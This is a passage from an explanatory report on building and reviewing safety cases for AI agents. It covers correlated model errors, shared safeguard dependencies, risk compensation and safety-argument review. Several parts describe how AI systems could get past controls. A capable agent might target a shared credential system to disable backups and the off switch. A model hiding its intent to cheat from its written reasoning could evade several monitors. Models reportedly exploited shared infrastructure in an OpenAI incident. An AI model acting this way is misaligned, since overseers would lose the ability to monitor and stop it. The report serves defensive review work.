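Buying the second model from a different supplier gives limited protection against shared errors. With accuracy held constant, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from Writer, chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time,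 although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Overlap can also distort the evidence for a safeguard. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it scored weaker models too highly because it accepted mistakes it would have made itself. A developer who uses a related model to measure a monitor's accuracy may therefore overestimate it. Checking a sample against human-verified answers would reveal the error.

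These percentages describe which wrong answer the models gave when both failed. Calculating a beta value also requires knowing how often both fail on the same case. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and answering multiple-choice questions differs from spotting sabotage in a program. Still, the link with accuracy gives no reason to expect better models to make more varied mistakes.

### Alignment methods that share weaknesses

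Some safety cases count several training methods as separate layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether that is justified. They compare seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods are close relatives. In one, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. In another, an AI system does the rating, and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if:

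- capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- the model learns early on to fake good behaviour
- narrow training on something bad, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in general
- judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it
- the model carries its training over to new situations in a dangerous way

Using all three would therefore add little protection against these conditions.

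Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair. In debate, two models argue before a judge. Representation engineering adjusts the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Debate might expose a model that fakes good behaviour, while representation engineering does not depend on judging being easy. Dung and Mai judge that the two share only the last condition in the list. Nobody has shown that debate works in the most capable models, so their assessment is a reason for research but not yet evidence for a safety case.

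Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain. It rests on argument rather than measured failure rates, and it is sometimes inconsistent. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The comparison is most useful as a model for reviewers, who can make the same kind of table for a developer's actual safeguards.

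### Tracing what the safeguards depend on

The safeguards around an AI system can look different but depend on the same thing. A company might use one model family for the agent, the monitor and the automated reviewer. One login system might issue the agent's permissions and control the off switch. One operations team might receive every alert, decide on every shutdown and restore every backup.

OpenAI's July incident involved a shared dependency, the package server that many jobs used. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that a supporting service must not offer a way around the isolation. It also called for several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and mitigation.

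A reviewer can look for shared dependencies in four steps:

1. **List what each safeguard needs.** This includes models, software, credentials, networks, power, suppliers, people and the information it acts on.
2. **Mark everything that two or more safeguards need.** The list should go at least one level deeper than the safeguard itself, as the panels at Fukushima illustrate.
3. **Ask what a capable system could disable in one step.** The reviewer should start with what the agent can already reach, then consider what one stolen credential or one software flaw would add.
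4. **Remove one dependency at a time and see what still works.** A paper exercise comes first, followed by a drill on a test copy of the system.

The information that safeguards use is easy to leave off the list. Three monitors from three suppliers may all read the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI notes that a model is harder to monitor if it omits its intention to cheat from that reasoning. Such a model could get past all three monitors at once.

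The third step matters because an agent pursuing a goal, unlike a flood, may search for the shared cause that removes the most obstacles. A beta value describes only how often a shared cause occurs by chance. If the credential system controls four safeguards, it is the obvious target, and a low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence that it would withstand an attack. OpenAI advises assuming that models may attack the systems that enforce the controls.

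The earlier check had a reviewer remove one protection on paper, whereas the fourth step removes a dependency, which can disable several protections at once. This happened at Facebook in October 2021, when a faulty maintenance command disconnected its data centres. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. The failure also disabled many of the internal tools engineers would have used to find and repair it, and the services stayed down for about six hours. A drill that cut off the network in advance might have revealed that the repair tools depended on it.

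Developers should also test each safeguard by itself. The Frontier Model Forum explains that separate tests help locate a weakness, and that combined tests can reveal problems in how parts interact, even when each part works correctly.

### Shared causes that nobody has listed

A dependency list has the same weakness as a hazard list, since nobody can show that it is complete. Knight and Leveson's students shared no code, but separating them further would not have helped because they shared a difficult geometry problem. A reviewer who listed their compilers, textbooks and teachers would not have found that common factor. Two models trained by rival companies on much the same internet text may share gaps that are just as hard to identify.

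For very reliable systems, testing can't establish that safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue this for separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1 time in 1,000, and a developer multiplies these figures to claim 1 joint failure in a million. Supporting that claim directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 million trials without a joint failure. If 1% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that makes both fail, the true joint failure rate is about 1 in 90,000, and 10,000 trials would have only about a 10% chance of revealing a joint failure.

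Diversity can still reduce failures substantially. In the 1986 experiment, an average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, and an average pair failed together on about 13. A system that failed only when both programs did would therefore have cut the failure rate by a factor of about 54. Multiplying the individual failure rates, as if the programs failed independently, would have predicted a factor of about 1,900, greatly overstating the benefit.

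Combining safeguards that work on different principles probably adds more protection than combining separate versions of the same one. A fixed spending cap, a human reviewer and an offline backup do not rely on the same interpretation of the agent's behaviour, and the cap does not rely on any. But nobody can calculate the gain in advance, and each extra system needs maintenance and can fail in its own way. Knight and Leveson point out that redundancy can even make a system less reliable, because it adds parts.

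### The coding agent's shared dependencies

Suppose the company with the coding agent has added two automatic checks, a reviewer that reads each draft and a monitor that watches each session. Both are language models from the same family as the agent. The company also has its earlier safeguards, including one credential per project, human review of drafts, backups and an off switch. Its list of shared dependencies might look like this:

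| Shared dependency | Safeguards that need it | What still limits the harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Automatic reviewer and monitor | Human review, the project's own tests and backups |
| Credential system | One-project limit, protection of backups against deletion, off switch | Nothing, if the agent gains administrator access |
| On-call team | Response to alerts, decision to stop, restoring of backups | The one-project limit on each session, but the fault continues |

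The second row is the most serious. With administrator access to the credential system, an agent could reach every customer's project, delete the backups and lock the staff out of the off switch. The largest possible *h* would then be every project the company serves, even though the safety case lists three separate safeguards.

The company can change this without predicting why an agent would do it. It can keep a second set of backups in an account with a separate login, where nobody can delete a copy for 60 days. It can also give the off switch its own credentials and a separate network connection. If the company then repeats the exercise, the agent can still reach every project, but staff can stop it and restore the files. They still can't take back leaked code. The company should then run a drill in which it shuts down the credential system on a test copy and staff try to stop the agent.

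The first row affects the number of harmed sessions. Suppose that in tests each automatic check misses 1 harmful session in 10 and blocks the rest. The unidentified fault would harm 730 sessions a year without them:

| How the two checks fail | Sessions harmed in a year |
|---|---|
| Independently | About 7 |
| With 30% of their misses shared | About 25 |
| Both always miss this fault | 730 |

The last row is a real possibility. The agent produced the fault without correcting it, so two models of the same family are more likely to overlook it too. The company could replace one of those models with a simple rule, such as holding any draft that deletes more than 20 files. The rule would not share the models' misunderstandings, but it would catch only faults that delete files.

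The company can measure part of the overlap by running both checks on the same 1,000 sessions with known faults. If each check misses 100 sessions and 40 of those are the same, both fail together 4% of the time, four times the 1% expected if their failures were independent. The safety case can use the 4% for faults like those in the test. But neither check has a measured miss rate for the unidentified fault, so the company should not subtract anything from the 730 on that account.

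## Checking what extra deployment the safeguards permit

The coding agent's unidentified fault still harms 730 sessions a year, but the agent now has limited credentials, separate backups and an independent off switch. Because of these safeguards, the company's managers may decide that the agent can serve three times as many people. If nothing else changes, the fault will then harm 2,190 sessions a year.

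Risk compensation is when people use a system in riskier ways because it has become safer. Users may take more risks, as when a programmer stops reading the agent's drafts because an automatic reviewer checks them. An organisation may also release a system to more people, or give it more freedom, because a safeguard exists. In the harm formula, careless users mostly raise *q*, *h* and *T*, while a wider release raises *N* even if every user stays careful.

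### How much of the benefit drivers use up

Most measurements of how users respond come from road traffic. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, relates the safety gain that engineers expect to the gain that follows:

actual reduction in harm = (1 + *f*) × expected reduction

The expected reduction assumes that nobody changes their behaviour, and *f* measures how much they do:

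- If *f* is 0, compensation is absent and the whole benefit remains.
- If *f* is between −1 and 0, compensation is partial.
- If *f* is −1, compensation is complete and the measure achieves nothing.
- If *f* is below −1, the measure makes things worse.

A positive *f* means that people become more careful. In one experiment on private roads, drivers in a stationary car chose the last moment they would cross in front of an approaching car. Extra acceleration gave them half a second more to spare, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. They used up 74% of the benefit, so *f* was −0.74.

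### Peltzman's study and its critics

In the 1960s the American government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and energy-absorbing steering columns, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. The economist Sam Peltzman compared trends in road deaths with economic and other variables and concluded in 1975 that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He argued that drivers have a demand for risk, so safer cars led them to drive less carefully and kill more people outside the car.

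Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted Peltzman's finding with several studies in which seat belts and the required vehicle designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no compensation by drivers. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but much less than the engineering benefit. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found sizeable compensation but could not estimate it precisely.

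These studies disagree partly because of their data. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests found compensation but relied on national or state totals. Such totals do not show whether any particular driver became less careful, and many other things that affect road deaths changed in the same years.

### Anti-lock brakes in Munich

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a trial with Munich taxis that avoided part of this problem. Researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels turning under hard braking so the driver can still steer. Random assignment prevented cautious drivers from choosing the safer cars. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour in 1985 and 1986.

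Taxis with the new brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, and the total number did not change. Evans points out that the extra crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced harm, though by less than engineers expected. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

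Later studies do not all agree. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, lent drivers six instrumented cars for two months each, with the anti-lock brakes working for one of those months. Brake type made no significant difference to how they drove. In *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely but did not go faster. Taxi drivers may compensate more because they gain from shorter journeys and have longer to learn what the brakes can do.

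### Seat belts

Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Drivers are more likely to wear a belt when the roads are dangerous, so a simple comparison can make belts look harmful. Cohen and Einav instead examined the changes in belt use that followed new laws, which states adopted at different times.

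Greater seat belt use reduced deaths among people in cars. If compensation were important, deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should have risen, but Cohen and Einav found no significant effect. They reproduced some earlier findings of compensation, but the effect disappeared when they accounted for drivers' reasons for wearing a belt.

They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's figure of 5,536. That shortfall alone is not evidence of compensation. For example, the most reckless drivers may be the last to buckle up, so a law may mainly reach people who were less likely to crash.

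*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths in cars by 5% to 9%, and most estimates again showed no effect on deaths outside cars. But when populous states were given more weight, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside cars after states strengthened an existing law. Compensation for seat belts therefore seems small, but the data do not rule it out.

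### Building behind levees

A levee can lead a town to build more on the land it protects. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the US Army Corps of Engineers planned a larger levee system. The planning researcher Raymond Burby reported in 2006 that the Corps expected 21% of the benefits to come from protecting existing property and 79% from new development that the levees would make possible. When levees and floodwalls failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the water reached many homes built since Betsy.

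One city cannot show how common this is, and planners may put levees where they already expect growth. In 2023, Meng Ding and colleagues compared levee-protected areas across the United States with the surrounding counties and found that building on floodplains sped up more after levee construction than it did in the counties as a whole.

Suppose a town of 100 houses floods once in 10 years on average, and a levee reduces this to once in 100 years. The average loss falls from 10 houses a year to 1. If the town then grows to 1,000 houses, the average returns to 10 a year, but a single flood now destroys 1,000 houses instead of 100. A reviewer who looks only at the average would miss the change in the largest *h*.

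### When to expect compensation

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One racing between 1963 and 1973 left driver casualties unchanged on average. Evans describes a five-year study of 400 painted and 400 unpainted pedestrian crossings, in which pedestrians were about twice as likely to be hit by a car at the painted ones.

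| Safety measure | Evidence | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belt laws | American states, 1983 to 2019 | Absent or small in most estimates |
| Anti-lock brakes in private cars | Same drivers with and without them | None detected |
| Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis | Random assignment | Complete for the number of crashes, probably partial for harm |
| Formula One safety changes | Casualties, 1963 to 1973 | Complete on average |
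| Painted crossings | 800 crossings over five years | More than complete |

In 2000 the traffic safety researcher James Hedlund suggested four questions for predicting where a new measure will fall in this range. Do people notice it? Does it affect what they do? Do they gain by taking more risk? Are they free to change their behaviour? A racing driver would answer yes to all four, whereas few motorists know about the steel beams inside their car doors. A programmer whose agent stops asking for permission notices the change at once, saves time by checking less, and usually works unsupervised.

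### The growth calculation

Wider release can cancel a safeguard's benefit even if no users are careless. This happens sooner for unidentified hazards, because developers design and test most safeguards against hazards they already know about.

Suppose known hazards cause 10 units of harm a year and unidentified ones cause 2. A safeguard removes 90% of the first and 20% of the second:

| Amount of use | Known hazards | Unidentified hazards | Total harm |
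|---|---|---|---|
| Original use, no safeguard | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Original use, with the safeguard | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Three times the use | 3 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| Ten times the use | 10 | 16 | 26 |

If use triples, total harm is still lower than before. At ten times the use, total harm is more than double its original level, and over 60% of it comes from unidentified hazards. A company that tracked only known hazards would count 10 units of harm, the same as before, and might conclude that the safeguard had fully offset the effect of the growth.

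To find the break-even point, let *K* and *U* be the original harm from known and unidentified hazards, and let *a* and *b* be the fractions of each that the safeguard removes. If use grows by a factor of *g*, then:

total harm = *g* × ((1 − *a*) × *K* + (1 − *b*) × *U*)

In the example, the total returns to 12 when *g* is 12 / 2.6, or about 4.6. This break-even factor depends on *U*, which nobody knows. If *U* were 10 instead of 2, the factor would be only about 2.2.

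A developer can avoid estimating *U* by keeping *g* below 1 / (1 − *b*). Neither known nor unidentified harm then exceeds its original level, as long as the safeguard works at least as well on known hazards as on unidentified ones. If *b* is 20%, use can grow by up to 25%. If there is no evidence that the safeguard reduces unidentified harm, *b* is 0 and the rule allows no growth.

The calculation assumes that harm rises in proportion to use. But greater autonomy can also raise the harm per session, because the agent does more before anyone checks it. If use triples and each session becomes twice as harmful, the total in the example is 15.6 rather than 7.8.

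A philosophical argument in *AI Safety* (2024) takes this concern further by comparing safety measures to the chalk that helps a climber grip the rock. If she is going to fall anyway, chalk only lets her fall from higher up. Similarly, a safeguard that only postpones an AI system's first serious failure may let the system become more powerful before it fails. This conclusion assumes that the failure will come and that its harm grows with the system's power. A rope would help the climber even if she were certain to fall, because it limits how far she drops. The argument is therefore weaker against safeguards that cap *h* than against those that only reduce *q*.

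### What the evidence from AI shows

Some AI safeguards are partly meant to let people use AI more widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that confines the agent to chosen folders and approved network connections, so it can run commands within those limits without asking. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The figure counts prompts, so it does not measure whether people also chose riskier tasks or suffered more harm.

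Users also grant more freedom as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to above 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of work steps to 9%, so experienced users were still supervising. In its own account, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic adds that some users may be changing a default they never liked. Nobody compared similar users with and without a safeguard, so calling this risk compensation is an inference.

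In August 2026 the company itself widened the agent's autonomy because it had a safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, would replace most requests for approval on several plans. Anthropic justified the change with tests against human approval:

- In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.
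- Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.
- Business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to code.

If the ratio in the flagged sessions held for all sessions and use grew by 25%, serious harm would be about 48% of its earlier level. Use would have to reach about 2.6 times its earlier level to cancel the benefit. However, these are the company's own figures, users chose which mode to run, and flagged sessions are not a fair sample of all sessions. A model graded the harm, so the figures would omit any harm it could not recognise. The results are evidence about *a* but provide little evidence about *b*.

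Company policy can explicitly make release depend on safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches its High capability level. Without them, the public could not use the model, so all the harm that remains despite the safeguards is additional. Such a policy shows that safeguards permit wider release, but not how much use they cause, because better models and lower prices also attract users.

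Organisations can also add safeguards without granting full autonomy. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that help scientists run computing jobs. The agents may edit files in the user's project freely, but a person must confirm every job they submit. The developers have not moved any type of action to the level that needs no confirmation.

### Counting the benefit

Wider use can be worthwhile even when it increases total harm. In the growth calculation, the safeguard cuts the harm per unit of use from 12 to 2.6. If each unit of use also brings a benefit of 20, the net benefit rises from 8 before the safeguard to 174 with the safeguard and ten times the use. Drivers who arrive sooner and families who find homes behind a levee also benefit.

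But the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed. For example, a driver who goes faster saves time but puts part of the risk on pedestrians. A developer may argue that the benefit justifies more harm, provided it says so openly and does not present the safeguard as evidence that harm has fallen. This argument is much weaker when the harm is a catastrophe that no benefit could make up for.

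### Writing the limits into the safety case

A reviewer should therefore ask how much use and autonomy the safety case permits, and what will reopen it when either grows. Suppose the company with the coding agent wants to expand from 100,000 sessions a day to 150,000. It has no evidence that its safeguards reduce harm from the unidentified fault, so it must accept that such a fault could harm 1,095 sessions a year instead of 730. The entry might read:

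| Condition | Permitted | Reopen the case when |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 150,000 sessions a day | Use reaches 130,000 |
| Permissions | One project per session, and no publishing | Anyone proposes a new tool or wider access |
| Supervision | A person reviews every draft | Customers can accept drafts automatically, or reviewers miss too many planted faults |

The company reopens the case at 130,000 because a review takes time. If use doubles every year and the review takes two months, use will grow by about 12% in the meantime, to roughly 146,000.

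The company should also measure autonomy, because the settings may not describe what people do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the policy states. It recommends recording how long people take to approve proposals, how often they edit or reject them, and whether they notice faulty ones inserted as a test. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the company should insert some of its faulty test proposals late in the day.

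An average can also hide the users who delegate most. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 53% of developers gave agents high autonomy for testing and 39% did so for security and compliance, but autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. The company should therefore report how many customers accept nearly every draft without reading it, and review that group separately even if total use has not changed.

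## Writing and reviewing the safety argument

The company with the coding agent has chosen its safeguards and decided how much use to permit. It now has to turn these decisions into an argument that someone outside the team can check, starting with a top claim that the evidence can support.

### Two versions of the top claim

A company could easily write this:

> The coding agent is safe against unknown hazards because limited permissions, backups, human review, automatic monitoring and an off switch provide several layers of protection.

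The claim contains no quantity, so it is hard to say what evidence would disprove it. It lists safeguards without stating what each one limits. It is also wrong, because the agent could leak a project's code and none of these safeguards would recover it.

The company can defend a narrower claim:

> While the conditions in the table below hold, one session can directly change or delete files in at most one customer project, and the company can restore those files as they were the night before. This case sets no limit on harm from leaked code, misleading answers, or faulty code that a person accepts.

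Barrett and colleagues describe a choice between a very strong claim that deserves little confidence and a weaker claim that deserves more. They also distinguish a claim from confidence in it. A weather forecaster may predict sunshine and, based on past forecasts, be 95% confident in that prediction. Similarly, the company predicts a limit of one project, and the reviewer must judge how far to trust the argument behind that prediction.

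Each safeguard supports part of that argument:

| Safeguard | Limit | Condition | Evidence | Harm left without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One credential per session | A session can directly change one project | The agent cannot obtain a second credential | Testers and other agents try to reach a second project and fail | Damage from a fault that appears in many sessions |
| No publishing or access to live systems | The agent cannot directly change the software that customers are running | The build system keeps its publishing key away from tests | A planted draft tries to use the key and fails | Faulty code that a person accepts |
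| Separate backups | The company can restore the previous night's files for 60 days | Somebody reports the damage in time | Staff restore a sample of projects against the clock | Leaked code, and work done since the backup |
| Off switch | Every session ends within an hour of the order | The agent cannot reach the switch | A drill in which an agent tries to keep running | Harm before anybody gives the order |
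| Cap on use | 150,000 sessions a day | Software enforces the cap | A test exceeds the cap and the service refuses the extra sessions | Whatever the permitted sessions do |

The table leaves out the human reviewer and the two automatic checks because nobody knows how often they would miss a fault that is not on the list.

The company can fill in every row without knowing what the unidentified fault is. But the first row holds only if the testers have tried every way of getting a second credential. The company therefore has to claim that it has found every route to that credential, which is a much smaller claim than having found every hazard, and testers know where to start looking.

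### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason a claim could be false. The company can respond by changing the system, narrowing the claim, or showing that the reason does not apply.

For example, a reviewer might ask what happens if a fault damages many projects on the same day. The company's staff can restore 50 projects a day, but known faults already take up 5 of those. That leaves 45 a day, or 2,700 over the 60 days during which nobody can delete the backups. If a fault damaged 5,000 projects in one day, 2,300 would still be waiting when that protection ran out. If the company learned of the damage only after 25 days, staff could restore 1,575 in the time left.

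Each row of the table was correct, but together the rows did not support the claim. The company could protect the backups for longer or restore projects automatically. Otherwise, it should limit the claim to 2,700 projects damaged in a day and reported that same day.

Barrett and colleagues recommend including outside reviewers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They also suggest that the company decide which defeaters to investigate first by considering how much each one would reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove correct, and how much work it would take to resolve. Checking whether tests can reach the publishing key may take an afternoon and could invalidate a whole row, so it should come early.

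Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method in which language models, rather than a panel of human experts, estimate how likely a defeater is. Other people can repeat the procedure, which is an advantage over private judgement. However, language models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement may be weak evidence that an estimate is right.

### Testing a completeness claim

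The 2025 paper by Barrett and colleagues includes a checklist of defeaters for arguments that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues object that the paper's template puts evidence directly beneath its claim of no risk from novel attacks, with no argument connecting the two. A developer could list a hundred failed attacks there without explaining why they represent every attack that somebody might invent.

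A checklist for cyberattacks does not cover everything a coding agent might do. The company can apply the same approach to its own hazard list:

| Why the list may be incomplete | Example for the coding agent | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The team searched within fixed categories | It looked for security flaws and deleted files, but not misleading explanations | Open-ended testing by people who have not seen the list |
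| The team left out a hazard that it did not understand | Nobody knows how relying on the agent for years affects programmers' skills | Limit the harm, or state that the case excludes it |
| The team examined each part separately | The build system could run the agent's code with the publishing key | Map who and what controls each action, as in STPA |
| The searchers had similar experience | All the testers were professionals, but many new users are beginners | Add beginners to the test group |
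| The system has changed | The supplier has updated the model | Repeat the search before using the update |

Even after dealing with all five, the company could not claim its list was complete, but it could show where it had looked. That would help the reviewer judge how much the safeguards may have to cover.

### What the reviewer should ask

The questions below start with what the argument claims, because there is little point in testing the evidence for an unclear claim. Any answer in the last column should stop approval until the company fixes the problem.

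| | Question | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What quantity does the top claim limit? | "Risk" or "harm", with no unit |
| 2 | What is the most harm that one event could do within that limit, and who has agreed to accept it? | The company knows only the average, or nobody has agreed |
| 3 | How did the company look for hazards? | It did not, because the safeguards cover everything |
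| 4 | Which hazards did it leave out because it did not understand them? | It left out a possibly severe one and has nothing to limit the harm |
| 5 | What must stay true for each limit to hold, and who checks? | Nobody checks |
| 6 | Which limits depend on somebody noticing a problem? | The limit on severe harm does, and the company has tested detection only on past incidents |
| 7 | What single failure would remove several limits? | One that would leave severe harm without a limit |
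| 8 | Has anything as capable as this system tried to get past the safeguards? | Only an older, weaker model has tried |
| 9 | What harm has no limit, and why is that acceptable? | "None", or no reason |
| 10 | How much use and autonomy does the case permit, and what will reopen it? | There is no figure, or no one has the job of watching it |

The coding agent's case fails at question 9 for customers whose code is secret, because the agent can reach the internet and nothing limits the harm from a leak. The reviewer could approve it for open-source projects, whose code is already public, provided they contain no passwords or other private data. Other customers would have to wait until the company cut off the agent's internet access or found another way to limit leaks.

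A reviewer should ask for evidence of how a safeguard has worked in use, as well as for its specification. For example, OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the 35-second limit for stopping a research job. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published how many jobs it has stopped this way or how many stops followed false alarms. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell how well the system performs in practice.

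Feakins and colleagues warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made. A reviewer can reduce that risk by writing down, before reading the case, which answers would lead to refusal. Feakins and colleagues also argue that a safety case should begin with development and continue until the company retires the system, so the reviewer should return to these questions after release.

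### Four positions on substitution

The substitution argument has a strong version, in which safeguards replace the hazard list, and a weak version, in which they cover hazards the list missed. OpenAI, the safety-assurance researchers, the proponent of STPA, and the critics published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) do not endorse the strong version, but they disagree about what a developer needs beyond the list.

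Feakins and colleagues treat risk management as the foundation of a safety case, beginning with hazard identification. They criticise arguments that a model is safe because tests before release found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence. Their approach conflicts with the strong version, because a developer that skips hazard identification cannot explain why it chose these safeguards and not others. The weak version fits their approach well, because withdrawing a permission or separating the backups is a design decision. However, careful hazard identification does not tell a developer how much harm the missed hazards could do, so the developer still needs separate evidence about the limits.

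Mylius would use STPA to improve the list of hazards. He considers the objection that AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify high confidence, and replies that STPA would still give them a more accurate picture of the risk. STPA also helps analysts test the conditions on which the safeguards' limits depend, for example by asking what happens if staff press the off switch too late or a credential lasts too long. Even a supporter of the strong version would need that analysis. However, it does not establish the size of a limit, so STPA complements hazard-agnostic safeguards but cannot replace them.

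In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer sharply criticize five company frameworks dated from December 2023 to March 2025. MIRI, a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from superintelligent AI, published the paper in a series whose pieces represent only their named authors' views. They argue that most companies tried to manage the threats they understood and some tried to learn about others, but provisions for threats that nobody yet understood were largely absent. Anthropic's policy, for instance, called for a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not understand the danger well enough.

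Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including the part from unknown threats, and to stop when it exceeds the expected benefit. They accept that the estimate would be a guess, and would have the developer write it down and revise it as understanding improves. AI developers lack the record of earlier systems that the NASA-funded method relies on, so a written guess would reflect the developer's beliefs more than the true risk. It would still be useful, because outsiders could compare it with later incidents.

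Their argument also challenges the weak version, which works only if the safeguards can limit the harm from missed hazards. Collman and colleagues observe that a bridge collapse can be deadly but cannot kill a billion people, whereas nobody knows the limits of what a frontier model might do. The coding agent is more like the bridge, as long as it can reach only one project. A much more capable model might remove its own restrictions, and then the limits in the safety case would no longer hold. So whether the weak version works depends largely on the system. Some details of their review are out of date, since OpenAI revised its framework in 2025 and Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026.

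In recent posts, OpenAI relies on safety cases and several layers of protection. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for successful actions, and do not cover deployment. Some recommended measures, such as tamper-proof records of agents' actions, work even if nobody has identified the hazard. Others, such as penalising models that cheat and automatically pausing a run after a serious alert, depend on recognising bad behaviour.

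In November, OpenAI described its protections as layers that reduce reliance on any one safeguard. They include a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. This matches the weak version, because the company also tracks named risks in its Preparedness Framework. A reviewer would still need to know what each layer limits and whether one cause could make several layers fail.

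On 30 November, OpenAI proposed something closer to the strong version. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Developers would measure models partly by perplexity, which indicates how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

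Measuring perplexity does not require a hazard list, but somebody has to find the perplexity level at which monitoring becomes unreliable, and a monitor can still miss harm that it does not recognise. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI had promised to slow or stop systems that it "cannot sufficiently safeguard". A reviewer can hold the company to that promise only if "sufficiently" is defined. OpenAI argues that common limits would let a developer be cautious without falling behind its rivals, and it cites the cost of its own pause in September.

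### What the EU code requires

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models that pose systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others by listing possible risks to areas such as public health, safety and fundamental rights, then working out which could be systemic. For each systemic risk, they develop scenarios of how the harm could happen. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and they must leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

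The code therefore combines a hazard list with some allowance for what the list and the tests may miss. A developer could not satisfy the code with the strong version alone, because signatories must identify risks.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed twelve companies' frameworks and gave each a score between 0% and 10% for processes to find new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, indicated that adversarial testing might reveal some, and NVIDIA said it might test for emerging risks, but none described a process designed to find them. Companies have since replaced some of these frameworks.

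In May 2026, OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how its practices align with the EU code and California's law (OpenAI, 2026). It notes that the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A reviewer should therefore check which definition a safety case uses, because a harm might count under one and not the other.

### Unknown scenarios in the car industry

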